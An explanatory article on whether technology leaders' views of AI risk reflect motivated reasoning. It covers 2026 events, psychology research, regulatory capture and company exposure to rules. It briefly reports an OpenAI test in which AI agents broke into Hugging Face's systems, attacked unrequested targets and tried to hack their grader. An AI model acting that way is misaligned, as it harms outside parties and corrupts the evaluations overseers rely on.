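# Motivated reasoning by technology company leaders about AI risk and regulation

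## The leaders, the rules they face and the charge of bias

Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true, while sincerely believing that the evidence supports it. It matters for AI policy because governments learn much of what they know about AI from the people who sell it. A technology leader (a founder, chief executive or other senior decision-maker of a company that builds, funds or supplies technology) may tell a legislature how dangerous AI is and which rules it needs, while having money, power or standing to gain or lose depending on which beliefs or rules prevail. Some critics accuse these leaders of understating the dangers to escape regulation, and others accuse them of exaggerating the dangers to obtain regulation that suits them. The White House made the second accusation in September 2026.

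### The warnings of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running an internal test of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. During the test, the agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the accident on 3 September in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He said rapid progress and models with superhuman abilities were reason enough for care even without the accident, though he did not want to "fall into doomerism". The same month Jacob Coxon, an engineer at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, resigned in a post on X and called for a pause in development.

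On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

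Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) would give outside evaluators employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law hinders such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

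Altman endorsed the idea over the same weekend, and Elon Musk of SpaceX also responded favourably, but President Trump did not. On Monday 14 September he wrote on social media that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to the Associated Press story *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026), he also mocked the executives' business sense by asking them when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. That day he telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live interview, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI.

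Trump's allies explained the executives' motives differently. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had also suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections and to the threat open-source AI posed to the leading companies. Two days after Trump's posts, Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

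On 23 September, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, in New York. The fullest account of Altman's speech there is Stanciuc (2026), *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. Altman named two main dangers: that people lose control of the future to AI, and that a small group uses AI to gather power for itself. He said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. He asked for common standards for testing and oversight and for rapid reporting of incidents. He added that the standards should not lock in incumbents, which suggests that he expected critics to raise that objection.

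Amodei told the same meeting that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", then said that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing such risks. Elizabeth Schulze and Michelle Stoddart, who reported both remarks in ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), pointed out that both companies had released new models since first calling for a slower pace. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global governance. By contrast, Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) that the executives were saying the world could not leave the matter to them, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right".

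Four days later Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain. ABC News carried her report as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The experts, analysts and former government evaluators she drew on thought the two companies were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight, shortly before the midterm elections and before both hoped to sell shares to the public. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois, for OpenAI, replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Both companies cited their conduct as evidence of good faith, which is the right kind of evidence, but neither addressed the possibility that financial interest has influenced a sincere person's judgement.

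The month ended with a compromise of sorts when Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino reported on 30 September in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Amodei and Huang both attended the White House meeting, along with Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

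### What motivated reasoning is

"Hoax", "psyop" and "ploy" imply deliberate deception. Motivated reasoning is a different charge, and in some ways a more awkward one, because the person accused of it can sincerely believe what they say.

The standard account comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a 1990 review of the evidence by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She distinguished people with an accuracy goal, who want the right answer and use the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate to the question, from people with a directional goal, who want a particular answer and lean towards the beliefs and methods most likely to produce it. The bias works through ordinary thinking, affecting which memories come to mind, which studies people re-examine and how much proof seems like enough.

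One of Kunda's own experiments shows the pattern. She gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was a serious health risk for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine, and so had more to lose if the article was true, found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, whom the article did not threaten, consumption made no such difference.

Kunda also argued that people cannot believe whatever they please. They try to be rational, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it in a way that would seem reasonable to a neutral observer.

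An executive can have both kinds of goal at once. A chief executive deciding whether a model is safe to release wants the true answer, since a disaster could ruin the company, but also wants the answer to be yes. The limit on what executives can talk themselves into believing is also looser when the evidence is weaker. An executive cannot easily talk himself into a false belief about last quarter's revenue, but he can more easily settle on a convenient estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Altman's two figures differ by a factor of a hundred, and a leader who prefers a high or a low figure can find serious people to cite.

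### What "AI risk" covers

The term "AI risk" covers very different things. It includes harms that have already happened or are happening now, such as the use of AI in weapons and mass surveillance, environmental damage from data centres, and intrusions like the one at Hugging Face. It also includes economic disruption and misuse, where a person uses a model to mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Altman's worry about concentrated power is about a political risk that would remain even if every model did exactly what its owner wanted. The most extreme risk is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend and can no longer stop, with human extinction as the worst case. A leader can be alarmed about one of these and relaxed about another, so a regulator learns very little from hearing only that someone "takes AI risk seriously". It can also be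 convenient for a leader to talk about one risk rather than another. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was drawing attention away from dangers that exist today, and gave military AI as her example.

### The rules at issue

Rules differ as much as risks do, and a company may welcome one kind while fighting another. Five kinds recur in the debate.

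- Published safety frameworks. A developer has to write down how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them, and then publish the document. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires this of large frontier developers, together with protection for whistleblowers and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers (2026) reported in *New York RAISE Act*.

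- Audits. An outsider checks whether the company does what its framework says. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

- Approval before release. A regulator can refuse to let a model out. American practice stops short of a general requirement: a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates some companies' models, and the companies submit them voluntarily. The nearest thing to a refusal so far is the temporary ban that the Trump administration placed on one of Anthropic's more advanced models.

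- Liability. Courts make a company answer for harm under general law, with no special AI statute. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's law on unfair business practices. They want a halt to the most advanced development, not damages. Claims Journal (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, reported that the suit cites company leaders' own warnings about the threat to humanity. Sounding the alarm can therefore carry a legal cost.

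- Export controls on chips. These fall first on suppliers and not on model developers. Since 19 November 2026 an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explained in a separate note that month.

Amodei has since asked for more than this list. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. Risk assessments, testing and auditing resemble what some states already demand, and embedded evaluators, who had by then begun work at Anthropic, extend the same idea. The other two principles are limits on speed, one to prevent full recursive self-improvement and the other to pace the frontier as a whole. In its own policy post, OpenAI put more weight on industry-led standards, "with or without government support", while accepting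 that global standards might slow the advance of its models.

### The charge, in both directions

The older and simpler accusation is that leaders play risk down. Rules cost money and delay products, so a person whose fortune depends on those products has a motive to believe the dangers are exaggerated. Huang fits this description. He calls the risks overblown, and his company, Nvidia, sells the chips on which AI runs. A slower build-out could reduce demand for those chips, and stocks slipped at that prospect on the Monday after Amodei's essay. Huang may be right about the risks, but his view also suits Nvidia's shareholders.

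Amodei and Altman face the opposite accusation, that their warnings about AI serve their companies' interests. A warning that a product could end the world is also a claim that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may help a company sell shares. Such warnings may also lead to rules that established companies can meet and newcomers cannot. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a careful version of this case. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asked why Anthropic should set the pace when it was winning the race, preparing to list its shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. His objection holds even if Amodei's fear is genuine. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers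 time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but a sceptic could read it as evidence of a commercial motive.

Trump and Sacks both reject the warnings, but they make opposite assumptions about whether the companies would gain or lose money. In his question, Trump assumes that strong regulation would ruin the companies asking for it. If so, their request is a statement against interest, meaning a claim that could harm the speaker, and is more credible than usual. Sacks assumes that the companies would profit from the panic, which would make their request less credible. They cannot both be right about the same rule, and determining which of them is wrong requires working out what that rule would do to each company.

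Neither charge settles whether AI is dangerous. Huang and Amodei looked at the same Hugging Face incident that September and came to opposite views of the danger. A financial motive on either side does not change the facts of the incident, but it can affect how much a listener should rely on that man's word for the parts outsiders cannot check.

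## Separating motivated reasoning from its rival explanations

Motivated reasoning is only one of at least five reasons a leader's view of AI risk can suit the company. Jensen Huang's view suits Nvidia, and Dario Amodei's may suit Anthropic, but this does not show how either man came to his view.

### Five explanations for a convenient view

Motivated reasoning is sincere, so it can look just like a judgment based on better information. Suppose a chief executive reads a test report with mixed results and sincerely concludes that a model is safe to release. She may have read the report generously because a launch was due, or she may know from experience that the failed tests are unreliable.

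A strategic statement is a claim made for its effect on others, whether or not the speaker believes it. David Sacks and his co-hosts were alleging strategic statements when they called the alarm of September 2026 a "psyop". Private emails that match a leader's public statements don't settle such a charge, because a careful strategist who expects a court to read his emails will write in them what he says in public, just as a sincere person would. Executives have reason to be careful, since the nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November cited the leaders' own warnings.

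Selection creates a difference between groups when people who already hold a view choose a job or are chosen for it. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and called for a pause, the average level of alarm among the remaining staff probably fell a little, though none of them had to change their mind. Selection is hard to tell from motivated reasoning in a founder who was optimistic before starting the company and is more optimistic ten years later. Selection can explain the original optimism and motivated reasoning the increase, but someone who interviewed the founder only now would learn just how optimistic they are today, not how much of that optimism came from each.

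A leader may also have better or different information. Frontier developers see their own models before outsiders do, and executives hear from engineers whom the public never meets. When a company's safety team is more worried than university researchers, the cause is hard to identify. Its members may have seen something alarming, or worried people may be more likely to apply for safety jobs.

Finally, two people can agree on the facts and have different values. Suppose both think that a year's delay would cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. One thinks losing a year of benefits would be 0.5% as bad as the disaster, so she favours delay. The other thinks it would be 2% as bad, perhaps because he is thinking of patients who would die waiting for new medicines, so he opposes it. His position is coherent and may have nothing to do with money. But if his company would lose revenue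 during the delay, an outsider cannot easily tell whether that interest led him to give the lost benefits more weight.

### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can combine in one person. Still, in their pure forms they give different answers to five questions.

| Explanation | Does the private belief match the public one? | Did the view exist before the stake? | Does it move when the stake moves? | Do people with the same information and no stake share it? | Does payment for accuracy change it? |
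|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Yes | No, or in a weaker form | Yes, perhaps slowly | Less often | Perhaps a little |
| Strategic statement | Often not | Not necessarily | Yes, and it can move at once | Only by chance | Yes, if the answer stays confidential |
| Selection | Yes | Yes | No | Only if they have a similar outlook | No |
| Better or different information | Yes | Not before the information arrived | Only if the information changes too | Yes | No |
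| Different values | Yes | Usually | No | They share the facts but may not share the policy | No |

No single kind of evidence is enough to separate motivated reasoning from its rivals. If a leader's private beliefs match her public statements, that counts against the explanation that the statements are strategic, but it fits the other four explanations equally well. A view that changes when someone becomes a chief executive is also ambiguous, because the new job brings both shares and confidential information, and either could change her view. The evidence is clearer when an executive's financial stake changes but her information does not, such as when she sells her shares but keeps her post.

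Paying people for accuracy is an imperfect test for motivated reasoning because bias can persist despite the payment. In the four experiments of *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023), participants judged whether conclusions followed logically from premises. Their ideology affected their answers when the content was political, and cash bonuses for correct answers did not remove the effect. An executive whose estimate of AI risk stays the same when offered money for accuracy could therefore still be biased. Other appeals may work better. Mullinix (2018) found that stressing civic duty sometimes led people to rely less on their party's endorsement and more on the content of a policy. Since nobody could be paid after correctly predicting human extinction, an experimenter would have to pay for accuracy on nearer questions, such as how many serious AI incidents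 will occur next year.

### Why a gap in beliefs does not prove bias

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for updating beliefs correctly in response to evidence. A person starts with odds that a claim is true (the prior) and multiplies them by how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. People who follow the rule can still disagree after seeing the same evidence if they started from different priors.

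The political scientist Andrew Little showed how closely a wish can imitate a prior. Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, modelled a person who wants an accurate belief but also likes believing some things more than others. Let qᵢ be the probability that an unbiased person would give to possibility i, and let vᵢ be how much this person likes believing it. The person's actual belief is then

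pᵢ = qᵢ·exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ qⱼ·exp(vⱼ)

where the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' theorem has the same form, with the probability of the evidence under each possibility in place of exp(vᵢ). A wish therefore does the same work in the formula as an extra piece of evidence.

When motivated reasoning shifts only a person's starting estimate, watching how they respond to new evidence won't reveal it. Suppose an unbiased reading of the evidence puts the odds that a new model is dangerous at 1 to 9, or 10%. A chief executive puts them at 1 to 90, or about 1%, because she wants the model to be safe. An engineer with no stake also starts at 1 to 90, because he honestly reads the history of technology as reassuring. Then an incident occurs that is five times as likely if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. Both multiply their odds by five, to 5 to 90, or about 5%,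 and they will keep agreeing after each new piece of evidence.

Little's working paper *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* states the general result. In his model, every person with a directional motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" who would hold the same beliefs after any signal. Comparing how two groups respond to information therefore cannot reveal motivated reasoning. Showing that a rational person could have reached Huang's view does not clear him either, because a person with a motive could also have reached it.

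Differences in trust can also be mistaken for motivated reasoning. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) compares two imaginary climate sceptics who both reject a scientific report. One wants to protect an existing belief, while the other wants the truth but has little faith in scientists. They reach the same opinion, but changing the first sceptic's mind would take a different motive, while changing the second's would take a source he finds credible. An executive who hears about a danger mainly from a competitor could be in either position.

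Even rejecting surprising evidence can be reasonable. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) noted that people may rationally find information less plausible when it is far from their prior beliefs. *Reasoning about climate change* similarly argues that when a report contradicts much of what someone knows, the more likely explanation may be that the report is unreliable. But Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, pointed out that people who formed their prior beliefs badly will carry the flaws into every later judgement. They also described a stricter standard, under which people should judge a study's quality regardless of whether they like its result. Experiments cannot settle which standard to use, because the choice depends partly on what rationality requires.

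Much of the experimental evidence for political bias has the same problem. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticised two common designs. In one, researchers keep a study's methods the same but vary whether its conclusion is welcome. In the other, they keep the information the same but vary whether it is attributed to a friendly or a hostile political source. These experiments are valid only if this difference affects people's reasoning solely through their motivation, but it can also affect reasoning in other ways. Suppose a researcher gave half of a group of AI executives a study finding that agents are safe, and the other half the same study with the opposite finding. If the executives thought the alarming version was weaker, they might be protecting their profits, or the finding might conflict with what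 they already believed.

In a 2024 experiment described by Hutmacher and colleagues, Celniker and Ditto tried to separate the influence of desires from that of prior beliefs. The researchers asked participants whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Participants then rated the methods of a fictitious study, some knowing its results and others not. Desires and prior beliefs both contributed to the bias. But a person may believe that a policy works because they want it to, so asking two questions does not fully separate belief from desire.

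A stronger method is to change the motive itself. Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* reported that scholars now mostly agree on this, but argued that nobody had yet done it cleanly. One of the best attempts is Little and Nunnari's *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (2025), which relied on the fact that the order in which a Bayesian receives information should not affect the final belief. Participants read about real American ballot propositions. In one study, the researchers varied whether people learned which party tended to support a proposition before or after reading the reasons for and against it. The order made no detectable difference.

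In their other study, the researchers randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Random assignment rules out different priors as the cause of that increase, and both groups had the same information. Little and Nunnari tentatively suggested that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing. Chief executives also argue for their companies' positions, but nobody has run this experiment on them.

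Where no such experiment exists, observers can still compare how plausible the explanations are. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, accepted that a creative enough critic can nearly always find an explanation without a motive. He argued that scientists should also ask which theory is simpler, fits better with other knowledge and makes surprising predictions that come true. For example, new information could easily explain why a leader's estimate of the danger moved with the company's interests once. It is a less plausible explanation for five such moves, some up and some down, because the new information would have to match the company's interests by coincidence each time.

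### "They profit, so discount their view"

Listeners seldom have evidence this good, and many rely on a shortcut. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The leader gains if people accept the view.
2. People who gain from a view are more likely to hold it, or to say that they hold it, even if it is false.
3. The leader's word is therefore weaker evidence than the word of an equally informed person with no stake.
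4. The listener is relying on the leader's word.
5. The listener should therefore be less confident than if the disinterested person had said the same thing.

This argument is reasonable within limits. It holds whether the cause is motivated reasoning, strategic statement or selection, so the listener does not need to know which. But it needs separate evidence that the leader gains, and Trump and Sacks made opposite assumptions about that. It also applies only when the people being compared are "equally informed". A leader who has seen unpublished test results may deserve more trust than a disinterested person who has not, even after allowing for the leader's stake.

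It is a fallacy to conclude that a leader's view is false because the leader has a motive for holding it. Logicians call this an appeal to motive, a form of ad hominem argument. The critic typically shows that a person could have had a motive, without showing that the person did have it or that it affected the view. If a leader would say "AI is safe" whether or not it was, the statement is not evidence either way, and the listener should rely on the other evidence. The motive also does not justify discounting reasons that the listener can check.

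### Conflict of interest, applied to both sides

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, argued in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that conflict of interest feeds doubt about AI risk. He wrote that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe, and that they fear a small concession could lead to extra safety costs, a slowdown or even a ban. He compared them to tobacco companies that assured the public that cigarettes were safe, and to oil companies that rejected concerns about climate change "despite knowing better".

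Those comparisons mix two explanations, strategic statements and motivated reasoning. A company that says something it knows is false is making a strategic statement. Yampolskiy also quoted the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, which describes motivated reasoning. Evidence that oil companies lied would not show that AI executives are deceiving themselves.

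Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, suggested in a passage that Yampolskiy quoted that an AI able to outperform humans could threaten people's sense of self-worth, and that some of them might therefore reject information about it even if it was true. Because this motive isn't financial, it could affect a professor with no shares as much as a chief executive, and comparing executives with people who have no financial stake would not detect it. Yampolskiy also cited Baum when he wrote that governments, thought leaders and activists may spread misinformation to steer the debate, so people outside industry can be suspected too.

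Sceptics can turn the same suspicion on those who warn about AI. Safety researchers depend on concern about AI for their grants, jobs and reputations, and a company that markets itself as careful gains customers from fear. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, replied that AI safety could not be a significant scheme to collect money. They wrote that if safety proved easier than expected and all the researchers lost their jobs, humanity would still be better off than if nobody had considered the problem. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not answer the charge of bias, because researchers who would lose their jobs if safety proved easy have a motive to believe it is hard. The paper is also inconsistent about the sceptics' motives. Its introduction promises to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy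 later concede that they cannot in good faith say whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive.

Motivated reasoning is a weak explanation if a critic can adjust it to fit any view. The critic can say that a developer who plays risk down wants to avoid regulation, or that one who plays it up wants to advertise a powerful product. In 2021 Yampolskiy wrote that history gives no reason to expect people in an industry to support regulation that would harm their personal interests. By September 2026 Altman and Amodei were asking for rules, but a critic could keep the theory by saying that the rules must benefit them. Karpf objected that Anthropic wanted to set the pace while it was winning the race, but if Anthropic had been losing, someone could have objected that it wanted to slow down the winner.

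To make an accusation of motivated reasoning testable, a critic has to say in advance what would count against it, such as a failed prediction. For example, a critic of Amodei could predict that his support for speed limits will weaken if the limits restrict Anthropic more than OpenAI. A critic of Huang could predict that he will become more worried about AI if safety rules start to increase demand for Nvidia's chips.

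## Working out what each company gains or loses from regulation

An analyst has to work out whether a leader's company would gain or lose from regulation before looking at the leader's view and testing whether self-interest has influenced it. Trump and Sacks made opposite assumptions about what the same companies stood to gain or lose. An analyst who starts from a leader's position and then searches for a benefit will nearly always find one. Since she would have found it whether or not the leader was biased, finding it doesn't change the odds of bias.

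The analyst needs to estimate regulatory exposure, meaning how much a given rule would change a company's costs, revenue or competitive position, and in which direction. Exposure depends on the rule as well as the company, so "Anthropic benefits from regulation" is too vague to check. The analyst picks one rule and works out what it would cost the company, what it would cost the company's rivals and whether customers would buy more or less. She writes down "gain", "loss" or "unclear" before looking up what the leader said.

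She also has to decide what would happen without the rule. A federal law that overrides state laws is a burden to a company if the alternative is no rules, but a relief if the alternative is fifty sets of them.

### How a company can gain from a rule

The classic account of why companies might want regulation is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by the economist George Stigler. He argued that industries often seek regulation and that it mostly works to their benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise to win these favours, while each of their millions of customers loses too little to oppose them.

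Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s. He expected stricter limits where lorries most threatened the railways' business, and looser ones where farmers ran many lorries. The results broadly supported him. He predicted what each group's interests would favour before he looked at the rules, and a test of AI leaders likewise needs to work out what each company gains or loses from a regulation before looking at what its leaders say about it.

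Airlines are the usual example of regulatory capture. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), Erick Erickson wrote that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares, approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years. Scholars still disagree about how common such cases are. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), Cass Sunstein wrote sceptically about capture theory, and Richard Epstein argued that interest groups still shape regulation but that industry often comes second.

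Capture can also produce too little regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that capture would lead to no rules, weak rules or rules that overemphasised some goals. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, catalogued the industry's methods and found that "regulation stifles innovation" was among its most common arguments. Sacks uses "capture" for companies that ask for rules, but in much of the research on AI, the greater concern is companies that oppose them.

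Companies can also gain from a rule that costs them money. If the rule costs a company's rivals more than it costs the company, the rivals have to raise their prices or shrink, and the company may earn back more than it spent (Steven Salop and David Scheffman, *Raising Rivals' Costs*, 1983). Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged this advantage in 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media. He said that Facebook had the resources to follow more rules and that doing so "just might be harder for a smaller company" (recalled by Nick Gillespie, *Reason*, June 2026).

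AI may reduce the advantage that regulation gives large companies. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) discussed how compliance costs burden start-ups more than large firms, and how AI systems could automate many compliance tasks. If they do, the fixed cost of following a rule will fall, and small companies will benefit most.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how groups with different motives can support the same rule. In the American South, Baptists wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws, which closed their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists supplied the public argument, and politicians could please both groups. Yandle's theory explains how rules gain support without assuming that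 the Baptists are insincere or that their argument is wrong.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" idea to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described chief executives who asked for regulation as the bootleggers, because rules would protect them from start-ups and open-source competition. Andreessen also had a stake, since his firm invests in start-ups. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes a corresponding tactic, in which an industry complains of regulatory capture to defeat a rule. Such a complaint may still be correct, but whoever makes it needs as much scrutiny as those asking for the rule.

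### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose three AI companies, called Large, Medium and Small, face two possible rules. The companies and all the figures are invented.

The first rule requires published safety frameworks and audits. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt, and every other company pays $20 million a year to comply. The second rule delays every new model by three months. In this example, 20% of Large's sales depend on having a newer model than its competitors, compared with 8% of Medium's and none of Small's, and the delay eliminates a quarter of those sales.

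| Invented company | Yearly revenue | Cost of frameworks and audits | Cost of a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $50 billion | $20 million (0.04% of revenue) | $2.5 billion (5%) |
| Medium | $600 million | $20 million (3.3%) | $12 million (2%) |
| Small | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Relative to its sales, Medium pays about 83 times as much as Large for the audits. Small pays nothing, so the threshold protects start-ups and puts the heaviest burden on companies just above it. A company that grew from $490 million to $500 million in revenue would take on a new cost equal to 4% of its sales, which gives it a reason to stay below the threshold.

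Large might profit from the audit rule. If it keeps half of each extra dollar of sales, it can cover its own cost by taking $40 million in sales from Medium, less than 7% of Medium's total. This is the situation Andreessen and Sacks have in mind.

The delay reverses the order, because Large sells the most and depends most on being ahead. Even if Medium closed and all its customers moved to Large, Large would gain $300 million a year in profit and still be more than $2 billion worse off.

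Large could still want the delay if it held back a rival of Large's own size or saved Large money. If all the companies slowed down together and Large could therefore avoid spending $3 billion on computers, it would gain $500 million overall. An agreed slowdown can help companies even when each would lose by slowing down alone, which is why competition law matters so much to the September proposals.

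A bill that contained both rules would cost Large and Medium each a little over 5% of revenue. An observer who knew only that Large's chief executive supported "the AI safety bill" could not tell whether that support was generous or self-serving.

Safety rules so far have been more like the audits than the delay. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that safety regulation adds at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model. The estimate is for leading American developers, and a small developer with the same paperwork and a cheaper model would pay a larger percentage.

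### Who is exposed, and what they say

The next table gives rough predictions of what five groups would gain or lose from regulation, based on what they sell. A company's own accounts could prove some of these predictions wrong.

| Group | Published frameworks and audits | Limits on speed, or approval before release | Chip export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier developers | Small cost, perhaps an advantage over smaller rivals | Large loss, unless rivals lose more or everyone saves money | Gain, because Chinese rivals get fewer chips |
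| Developers that release model weights | Small cost for the largest | Large loss, because nobody can recall released weights | Gain for American developers, loss for Chinese ones |
| Chipmakers | Almost none | Loss, if customers train less | Loss |
| Venture investors | Depends on which companies they own | Depends on which companies they own | Unclear |
| Small start-ups | None below the threshold | Unclear | Little direct effect |

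**Closed frontier developers.** OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and sell access to the models. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law. That fits the prediction, but the rule costs so little to comply with that a company could easily support it whatever its leaders believed. Anthropic also wants strict chip export controls, which fits the prediction too. An op-ed in the Washington Examiner pointed to the company's support for new liability rules and accused it of trying to "pull the ladder up" behind it. Support for liability rules fits that accusation less well, because a company as large as Anthropic is an obvious target for lawsuits.

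Amodei's support for limits on speed appears to go against Anthropic's interest. Karpf objected that Anthropic was winning the race, and the leading company has the most sales to lose from a delay. But a limit that kept the companies in their current order could still benefit Anthropic, so whether it would gain or lose depends on details that Amodei's principles leave open.

Large developers do not always welcome regulation as protection from smaller competitors. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed documentation and review requirements on developers of the most expensive models, but the governor vetoed it. OpenAI had opposed the bill, although a company that wanted regulation to keep out small competitors would have had good reason to support it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wrote that large parts of the industry fought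 even this narrow bill "with all their might". Anthropic first asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Meta, which releases the weights of its models, also opposed SB 1047, as its interests would suggest. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw it or watch how they use it, so duties that continue after release are hard to meet. Elon Musk also had a business reason to oppose the bill, because his company xAI was training large models and had released the weights of one, but he said that California should probably pass it. The bill would have burdened xAI too, which would weaken any argument that Musk supported it to burden OpenAI.

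Nvidia's position on export controls closely matches its interest as a chipmaker. In January 2025 it called the Biden administration's proposed worldwide limits on chip exports "unprecedented and misguided". Alexander accused some critics of safety rules of inconsistency because they warn that the rules would help China catch up, yet support selling it chips. The two positions are inconsistent as a strategy for staying ahead of China, but both make sense for a chipmaker because they raise its sales in both countries.

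Huang conceded one point against this interest. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Evidence of smuggling strengthens the case for tighter controls. But Huang was answering senators who were already investigating the smuggling, so he had less to lose by admitting it than if he had raised it himself.

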